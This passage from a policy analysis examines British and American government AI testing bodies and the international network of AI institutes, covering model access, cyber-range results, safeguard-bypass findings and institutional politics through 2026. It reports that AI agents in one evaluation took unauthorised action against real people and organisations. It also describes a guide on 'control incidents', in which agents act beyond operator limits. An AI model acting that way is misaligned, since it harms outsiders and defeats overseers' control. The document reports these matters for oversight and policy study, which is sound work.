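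The institute lost early access only to new models. On 28 September it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. But if the institute tests a model only after release, it cannot warn the developer in time to fix a weakness before the public, including criminals, can exploit it.

The Daily Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had then reversed its request, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models after working with developers and the US government.

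This was the hardest test of access the institute has faced, and the result is mixed. Nobody had complained publicly about the quality of its work. The companies withheld access because their own government asked them to, so three years of competent testing did not protect the institute from a political decision. A functionalist could reply that access came back quickly because the companies and the American agencies found the British tests useful. That is possible, but neither the White House nor the companies gave Reuters a reason for the reversal, and ordinary diplomacy between allies would explain it equally well.

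Even without the interruption, this access would be poor evidence for Mitrany's theory, because OpenAI and Anthropic give it to a national institute they chose rather than to a shared international body.

### What the tests found

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was its first public account of how the models it tested had changed over two years. In early 2024, the models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about a tenth of the time. By late 2025, they completed them about half the time. The institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier, but they found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tested.

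In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute had cut this estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that the next models beat that trend too. Part of the difficulty in forecasting is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. The institute has shown that a model can solve harder tasks when given more computing time, so a test with a low limit on that time understates the model's ability.

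The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* stresses that the network had no active defences.

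The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC, and on 1 December 2026 it published the results from the hardest, Zero Energy. This network has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A typical run by that model cost $168.

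The institute stated several limits of the test. It switched off both models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore cannot show that the models would defeat a well-staffed security team. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, however, so the results do show a large change within one generation of models.

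Zero Energy is also good evidence of the institute's standing with OpenAI. An outsider cannot switch off a closed model's safeguards, so the company must have let the testers work without them. That is much more access than OpenAI offers the public, and the company granted it less than two months after Washington's request lapsed.

Other specialists use the institute's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* compares the think tank's findings with the institute's Mythos evaluation. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free testing software.

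In 2026 the institute disclosed a serious failure in its own testing. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute traced the episode to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and tightened the security of its tests, but said that work remained. The disclosure probably helped its reputation for candour, but developers give the institute access to models in their most dangerous form and need to believe that it can contain them.

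### Whether anyone acted on the findings

Developers have changed safeguards because of what the institute found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's annual report, note that its testers discovered dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. In September 2025 OpenAI said the British testers' reports had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said British and American government testers had found a general way around its protections, and that it had redesigned part of them instead of patching the single flaw.

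Those changes only narrowly pass the test of uptake, because fixing a flaw before criminals find it spares a company embarrassment and usually takes little time. Delaying a profitable product would cost far more, and no developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of an institute's finding. The December cyber result did not lead to a delay or cancellation either. It supported the "Critical" risk rating that OpenAI had itself given both models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the institute published.

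The British government has responded more visibly. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and published the letter the next day (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that existing safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

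Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He set out four principles for an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027:

- people keep control of AI systems and can intervene when something goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies
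- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and gave the institute a new task. Before the G20 meets in Miami, the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The timing makes it hard to say how much the letter achieved. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and the Budget had already provided the £500 million. He told the committee that his intervention also came from conversations with other leaders and with people at the AI companies, some of whom wanted governments to act. The letter arrived the day before the hearing and probably gave scientific backing to a position he had been moving towards for weeks, rather than changing his mind.

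The G20 task is more interesting for a functionalist because a technical body that began by testing products will now draft standards for other states to consider. This resembles an extension to a new task, and the institute got it in large part because of its reputation. But one government assigned the work to its own agency for use during its own presidency, so other G20 members that adopt the standards will be following Britain's lead.

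### The promised law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November, Kyle said that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make the institute more independent of ministers. Two years later the institute still had no statutory footing.

Burnham's ministers have continued to talk about legislation without promising that law. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The government was then considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and energy, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. This was the only bill that Burnham's office named on 30 November. His office said the bill would bring data centres and outside IT providers under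 tougher security rules and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it did not mention any power for the institute to demand a model.

Narayan's advice to companies that could not control the risks was "do not release the system". Without a law, he and the institute can only advise.

A statute would help the institute deal with a reluctant company, since Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would help less against a foreign government. If the US government again told American developers to withhold their models, they would have to break the British law, defy their own government or leave the British market.

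## The United States testing centre and its two changes of name

The US government, whose request interrupted the British tests, has its own testing centre inside NIST. The centre has changed its name twice, once after a change of administration and once because President Trump dislikes the word "artificial". Its legal powers and budget stayed the same both times. Officials' decisions in 2026 about its access, publications and place in government affected its authority much more than the name changes did.

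### The AI Safety Institute

President Joe Biden's administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate advanced models and write guidance on testing them. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, became its first director in February 2024. The wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* (EA Crux Project, 2025) puts the institute's first budget at $10 million and the membership of its consortium of companies and other organisations at more than 280.

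Like its British counterpart, the institute could not require companies to provide a model for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, and the American and British institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The institute lost its political sponsor in January 2025, when Trump replaced Biden and repealed his main order on AI, and its director, Kelly, left in February. This was a harder test of survival than any the British institute has faced, since Labour's ministers broadly agreed with the Conservatives who had founded it.

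### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The centre became the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, listed voluntary standards and voluntary testing agreements among the centre's tasks.

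The centre's current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps these tasks almost word for word. The centre must concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and examine foreign models for back doors and hostile influence. It must also represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, and help ensure US dominance of international standards. American officials who take this duty seriously have to treat a common standard partly as a contest, not only as the shared problem Mitrany had in mind.

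The testing continued. NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay within the agency. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards and might have been expected to object. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recalls that the centre had seemed likely to turn from safety to accelerating AI, but it kept evaluating models, including some from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

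### "Super intelligence"

Trump signed the second renaming order on 29 September 2026. It made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

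The president's stated reason was that "artificial" described the technology badly. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "This is extreme intelligence." Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand AI while others were calling for limits on its development. Neither explanation is specific to the testing centre, which had become CAISSI by 12 October, when Reuters used the name.

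Giella notes that most developers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The centre's documents use the term for systems already on sale, so American standards for "SI" cover the same products that the network calls AI.

| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
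| Mandate | Evaluate models and write testing guidance | Serve as industry's main contact; test for security risks; assess foreign models; oppose burdensome foreign rules | The same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI" |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly until February 2025 | In 2026, Collin Burns for four days, Chris Fall for three months, then Arvind Raman as acting head | Arvind Raman as acting head; staff also report to the White House |
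| Money | $10 million at the start | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Access | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two on revised terms; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 | The agreements made under CAISI |

### More developers and more tests

The centre's largest gain in access came on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A government spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms. The renegotiated agreements reflect Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

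That announcement is also the primary source for the figure of more than 40 completed evaluations. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, and NIST did not break down the total, so it cannot be taken as a count of unreleased models. The total is also hard to compare with the British institute's count of more than 30 systems, which dates from five months earlier and may count several tests of one system as one.

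Developers often give the centre models with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can join the tests, and the centre convenes a task force of government specialists, called TRAINS, to comment on them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The companies agreed to this access under an administration that opposed most AI regulation when it took office. They may have valued the centre's expertise, but they also had commercial and political reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and the agreements do not show which mattered more.

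According to NIST, the centre also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is the kind of lobbying Haas described, though on behalf of a national body.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in response to models that could find and exploit software flaws. He had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive difference is that the final order gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, instead of up to 90.

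The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to write a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. The developer may refuse, because the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

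The government had now adopted pre-deployment testing as presidential policy. This was a success for the idea behind the centre, but less clearly for the centre itself, because the order put other agencies in charge of the new process. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that those agencies may build on the centre's evaluations and expected its experts to play a meaningful role. But Gizmodo, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work the centre was already doing.

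The most important judgement went to the NSA, an intelligence agency whose director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this concentration of authority because nobody outside the agency can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

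This job went mainly to the security agencies. A functionalist might have expected it to go to the centre, which had tested models for cyber risks for nearly two years.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In 2026, besides asking for early access, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These decisions burdened the companies, so they could have been strong evidence of uptake if the centre's findings had caused them.

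The Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs, formally took the decision on Mythos and Fable, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the centre was only peripherally involved. By Transformer's account, the real contest was among people with influence over the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Even Lutnick appears to have had less influence than they did.

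Chris Fall, then the centre's director, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested it a few days before it went offline. The people who made the decision may therefore have seen the centre's results. But there is no sign that the results determined the decision, or that the government had said in advance what result would lead to a restriction.

Senators noticed the missing standard and, in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, asked the administration to explain the process and standards it used when limiting access to advanced models. They wanted the explanation within 30 days and in unclassified form. They argued that clear rules would help national security by giving companies and their customers more reason to build and use American models. The September request to keep new models from the British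 institute had little to do with any test result either.

### Two directors and ten million dollars

The centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026) and was still doing both jobs in November. The centre had either a newcomer or a part-time head to argue its case for most of the period in which the government was designing its new testing framework and restricting models.

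The centre's budget has not kept up with its work. In the U.S. House's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress noted that NIST had received $1.85 billion the previous year, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the centre. The institute started with the same amount under Biden, when it had agreements with two developers instead of five.

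*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put the centre's funding at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Testers from other US agencies may make up part of the difference, and the centre can draw on the rest of NIST. Even so, the British government spends far more on its dedicated testing body than the US government does, although most of the leading developers are American.

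### Which findings the public can see

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Gizmodo names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

The objections came from both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, asking that the centre be free to publish again. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Senator Budd's office, 2026) presents this as a way to keep America's competitive edge. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick in August that recent assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship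 (*Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

The centre published some research in the second half of 2026, so the Associated Press exaggerated when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped. On 17 July the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, and it later published one of the model's successor. In the first, NIST reported that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking and attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open models. NIST also compared the best American and Chinese models over time. The centre's publications from that period also include a joint test with the British institute and a draft guide to measuring uplift, open for comment until February 2027.

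Since the June instruction, however, the list has included no report by the centre alone on a leading American model. Outsiders can learn how the centre rates China's models and how it thinks people should run evaluations, but much less about the dangers it finds in the models to which it has privileged access. Other governments might reasonably doubt such a selective record, even if every published result is correct.

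### A secret framework and a voluntary pact

A White House official said in early August that the administration had finished the testing framework required by Executive Order 14409 on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a set of voluntary cybersecurity assessments for developers. The government did not publish the framework.

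Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued to obtain the documents, as Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

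Keeping the exact questions and threshold secret is easy to defend. A developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worried the NSA most. These reasons apply less well to the rules on who may see a model, what they may do with it, and how a company can contest a decision, because knowing those rules would not make an outsider any better at hacking.

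On the day of the renaming order, technology executives signed a separate accord on regulating themselves. Trump praised it as "morally binding", according to a Deadline headline that Political Wire quotes. When asked whether the executives thought no regulation was needed, he spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing.

By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance with their new promises, or announced any arrangement for a technical body to check it. The centre was an obvious candidate because it already had agreements with five developers and had tested their models. Giving it that task would have been the kind of extension that functionalists look for.

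### Nearer to the president

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to Reuters, citing The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

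Two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account in November. They said the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about it.

The case for the move starts with the decision about Mythos and Fable, which people close to the president made even though the centre had the testers and its parent department had the legal power. The centre's experts have a better chance of being heard before such a decision if they are in the building. Some observers told the Associated Press that the division might also gain prominence and perhaps money. The British institute's access to the prime minister seems to have improved after its own move in July.

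Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Critics can point out that Cairncross reportedly helped to stop the centre's public reports before its staff came under his part of government. His office also asked the companies to withhold models from the British testers and refused to release the framework documents.

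Both sides may prove right, because the centre could gain influence while losing independence. A confidential adviser can change a president's mind without having any standing with the public. So far, the evidence for a loss of independence is stronger than the evidence for a gain in influence. The restrictions on publishing are already in place, while the extra money is still only hoped for and no decision is known to have depended on the centre's advice since the move. The comparison with the British institute is limited, because that institute has continued to publish since its own move.

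The organisation of federal AI policy has moved in the same direction. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. Clayton also chairs a White House task force on superintelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats.

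### Security clearance and foreign partners

A cyber test is useful for intelligence as well as safety, so the NSA may not want rivals to know that an unreleased American model can break into well-defended networks. The reasons to classify the whole test grow stronger as models become more capable.

Classified testing helps the centre at home because officials who handle classified work can join its evaluations, and companies can show it dangerous versions of their models without fear that details will leak. But a classified result is of little use to most of the network's members. The United States might share it with Britain, a close intelligence partner, but withhold it from Kenya or the European Commission. Those members would then have to accept an American assurance that a model was safe enough, much as they did before the network existed.

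American policy has added obstacles beyond secrecy. The centre's duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation gives its partners reason to look for a national motive in its technical advice, and the US government declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. When the centre described its work with the network in February 2026, NIST promised to keep advocating for both American interests and sound measurement. These aims are compatible when a better statistical method benefits everybody, but they are harder to reconcile when a common test would give foreign regulators grounds to restrict an American product.

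Closer ties with security agencies do not always lead to secrecy. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, and marked it for unrestricted sharing. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. Making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders can count. An action does not count if an attacker used a hidden instruction to trick the agent into it, because somebody did instruct it.

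The guide sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, assume it will often find and exploit mistakes in their security, and build ways to stop it quickly. After an incident, they should strengthen containment before they restart the agent, notify the government and share information publicly. The guide also recommends independent outside evaluators. Loss of control was among the main concerns of the founders of the first safety institutes, so the centre was still working on safety sixteen months after it removed that word from its name.

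Foreign institutes can use this guide and the centre's draft on measuring uplift without American permission. But to learn what the centre found when it tested a particular American model, they need the US government to share results that it has reasons to withhold, and it has been sharing fewer results with its own public since June 2026.

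## How the network is organised and why it dropped the word safety

The network's arrangements do not oblige the United States to share those results. The ten members have no treaty and no common rule on what each institute must tell the others. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes wrote that work on testing "may include" sharing the results of national evaluations. It qualified each of its four areas of work with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

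### A gathering of government offices

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch shows that the American institute became its first chair that November in San Francisco, where members still had to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet.

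Shortly before that meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, found no formal procedure for admitting members or taking decisions. They thought the network was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. They proposed that core members vote, associate members have some access to shared resources, and companies or universities be allowed to observe. A small secretariat would have permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States, and a few rotating ones. A joint fund would pay for the secretariat and help poorer members take part. They also suggested a secure channel for exchanging test results, like the one national financial intelligence units use to share information.

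The members appear to have adopted none of these proposals. The official announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 mention no secretariat, voting rule, membership class or common fund. Even the proposed secretariat would not have met Haas's condition for cultivated spillover, because its staff would have represented their own countries.

The network has never announced a budget either. At the launch, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but each government planned to spend its share through its own programmes and could withdraw it without the others' agreement. The United States used its foreign aid agency, Australia its national science agency, and South Korea its own institute, which was to receive $7.2 million over four years.

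Britain became Network Coordinator, the leading role, in December 2025. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the British institute, AISI, described this as its role "in 2026" and promised to lead the writing of more detailed guidance. Drafting gives the coordinator some influence over what the other members agree to, but no power to make them agree. The network has no staff of its own, so British government employees do the coordinating.

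In joint tests, the member that leads the work makes most of the decisions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each member's documented role in the three exercises the network had published by October 2026. The institutes in charge always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and Britain led at least part of all three. Influence therefore depends largely on having testers and computing power. Mitrany might have approved of this, since he wanted the task to determine who does what, but the testers and computers still belong to national institutes.

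The members are also very different kinds of office. Britain's is a research organisation that tests models itself, while the EU's AI Office enforces a law. Australia's representative at a 2025 meeting came from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which coordinated technical work by the national science agency, a university institute and two other organisations. Even at the beginning, some members were not called safety institutes. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, expected Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and the EU's office to take part because they played the role of an institute internationally. The members also study different risks, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*.

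These differences make some agreements harder than others. A research organisation can endorse a testing method because the science is sound, and withdraw the endorsement a year later. A regulator has to consider whether a company might cite the method against it in a dispute, and a coordinating department has to consult the specialists who would do the work. They can all agree most easily on general principles of good measurement.

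### What changed in San Diego

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cites a draft document that explained the change as a "re-focus" of priorities. The UK government used the same word in its press release, which is the fullest public account of the renamed network's aims. The table compares the press release with the mission statement.

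| Aim in November 2024 | Text of December 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advance AI safety and suggest ways to reduce harm | No mention | Gone |
| Study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Measure and evaluate its capabilities | Narrowed |
| Build common practices for testing | The same, now the main task | Stayed |
| Possibly run joint tests and share national results | Exchange knowledge about evaluation; no mention of joint tests or national results | Narrowed |
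| Share approaches to matters such as interpreting tests | Help countries "align on best practices" | Stayed, in more general terms |
| Involve countries in all regions and at every level of development | Support "partners" in developing tests | Narrowed |
| Build trust and spread the benefits of AI worldwide | Build trust so that people adopt AI, with new jobs and business opportunities | Trust stayed; the promise to share the benefits went |

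The word "risks" appears seven times in the members' mission statement but not at all in the British government's press release, where "safety" appears only in the network's former name. But all ten members agreed on the mission statement, while one government wrote the release for journalists, so an aim missing from the release may have survived in practice.

The later record suggests that most of the missing aims did lose importance. The San Francisco meeting covered AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. Australia and Canada led the publication of a research agenda on AI-generated content in July 2025, but from December onwards only testing featured in the official accounts of the network's work. The members had also agreed in San Francisco that a risk assessment should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. The consensus that AISI published in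 February 2026 included those two, but as qualities of a good evaluation.

The members had not agreed on how closely an evaluation should relate to risk. AISI listed as an open question whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how the characteristic they measure could lead to harm. Some people at the San Diego meeting pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, for example when they test performance on a public benchmark. At Bletchley two years earlier, governments had wanted tests because they feared what the models might do.

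### The official reason and the American one

The UK government said the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". This explains why the members wanted to concentrate on measurement, but not why they had to remove "safety", since they had been measuring AI systems under the old name for a year.

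The obvious alternative explanation is that the network changed its name to keep the United States as a member. No member has said so publicly, and the evidence is circumstantial. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February 2025. A month later NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, and in June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The think tank advised Europeans who wanted to work with Washington to describe their proposals as measures on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, and suggested the renamed network as a place to do so. In 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the consortium of outside organisations that had worked with the American institute.

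The word "safety" evidently did not keep the Americans away, because a US representative attended a directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, when the network still used the word in its title and public statements. The US centre had changed its own name a month earlier. Britain had its own reasons for wanting the change, since it had turned its institute into a security institute that February. By December neither of the two oldest members was called a safety institute, so the network's name was out of date regardless of the US government's view.

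*Position* (2026), a critique of the way governments rely on behavioural tests, offers a way to combine these explanations. It argues that the British and American renamings and the change in summit titles from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" each had an independent cause, but together moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before deployment. The network's new name fits this pattern.

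The new name probably also made membership easier for American officials to defend. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI founded the network in November 2024, although the centre did not have that name until the following June. The Trump administration thus claimed credit for a network it could have disowned as a Biden project. NIST said the centre was taking part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It would have been harder to justify belonging to an organisation devoted to AI safety in those terms.

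### A narrower task, or a missing purpose

Mitrany would have welcomed the change if the official reason is true, because measurement is a more definite task than safety. "AI safety" covers risks from fraud to the loss of human control, and members disagree about which ones matter and what to do about them. An American official and a European regulator can agree on how to score a test without agreeing on whether a government should restrict the model being tested.

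He could have accepted the American explanation too. Giving up a word to keep the country with most of the leading developers would be worthwhile, provided that the country went on contributing. It has continued to contribute to written guidance. NIST says that the February consensus reflects much of the centre's own work, and AISI says that the guidance completed in July builds on a NIST document. But the American contribution to joint testing had become small well before the renaming. The US institute helped to lead the pilot exercise of November 2024, but Adan and colleagues found only a minor contribution to the second exercise, in February 2025, and none to the third that July. The reports may have left out some of what the institute did. Still, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not name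 the United States among the participants in the second exercise.

A critic would object that the network still works on methods of measurement but no longer serves its original purpose. The members' shared need was to find out whether a powerful model was dangerous. A shared method helps with that only if someone applies it to the model and tells the other members the result. Before the launch, *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, described a network that would set safety standards, evaluate risks and reduce harm collectively. Governments might have given such a network authority over time, but they have less reason to give any to a group that advises evaluators on method.

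France's institute inadvertently made a similar point in a paper for the July 2026 meeting. It recommended that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. The network makes no such decisions itself, and its members each make theirs separately.

The critic's case is weaker on the members' work, because they have gone on studying dangers even though the network no longer describes this as its purpose. For the same meeting, Canada's institute wrote a paper on how much evaluators should publish. It advised withholding sensitive details of tests on cyber-attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Evaluators would not need that advice if they had stopped testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. The members also planned to concentrate next on AI agents, the systems most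 likely to act beyond their instructions.

The change counts against functionalism on the test of extension to new tasks, since the network's stated remit shrank. This is weaker evidence than it would be for an organisation with staff and money, because the members had little to take away. The choice of measurement suggests that this was the part of the original programme all ten governments were still willing to support in public.

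### Who still attends

The public record of attendance is thin. Officials usually list the network's members and do not say which of them came.

| Meeting | Known attendance |
|---|---|
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK and US; Kenya is not on the list |
| San Diego, December 2025 | The US centre hosted; no list of those present |
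| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | AISI announced the meeting in advance; no list of those present |
| Seoul, July 2026 | No list of those present; Singapore, Canada and France contributed papers |

The membership has not changed. NIST called the network's ten members "initial" in 2024, which Adan, Guest and Araujo took as a hint that the network would grow, but AISI named the same ten in July 2026. India is not a member, although the members planned to meet at its summit.

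Kenya was missing from the Vancouver list but had not withdrawn, since its staff wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing for the exercise that the network published at that meeting. A more important change is that the United States no longer appears in the record of joint tests, although it has kept its seat and helped to write the guidance.

The joint tests may have stopped, since Adan and colleagues found none published after July 2025. But the ten members completed their first joint guidance a year later, so the network was probably not falling apart. The members have kept up the part of their cooperation that doesn't require them to reveal what is inside an unreleased model.

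## Joint tests and common evaluation guidance

The network's members ran most of their joint tests on models whose weights anyone can download, so they rarely needed a developer's permission. They cared more about whether institutes in different countries could test the same model and get the same result than about whether the models were dangerous. If institutes can't reproduce each other's results, a government has little reason to rely on a foreign test, even if it trusts the testers.

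### How a joint test works

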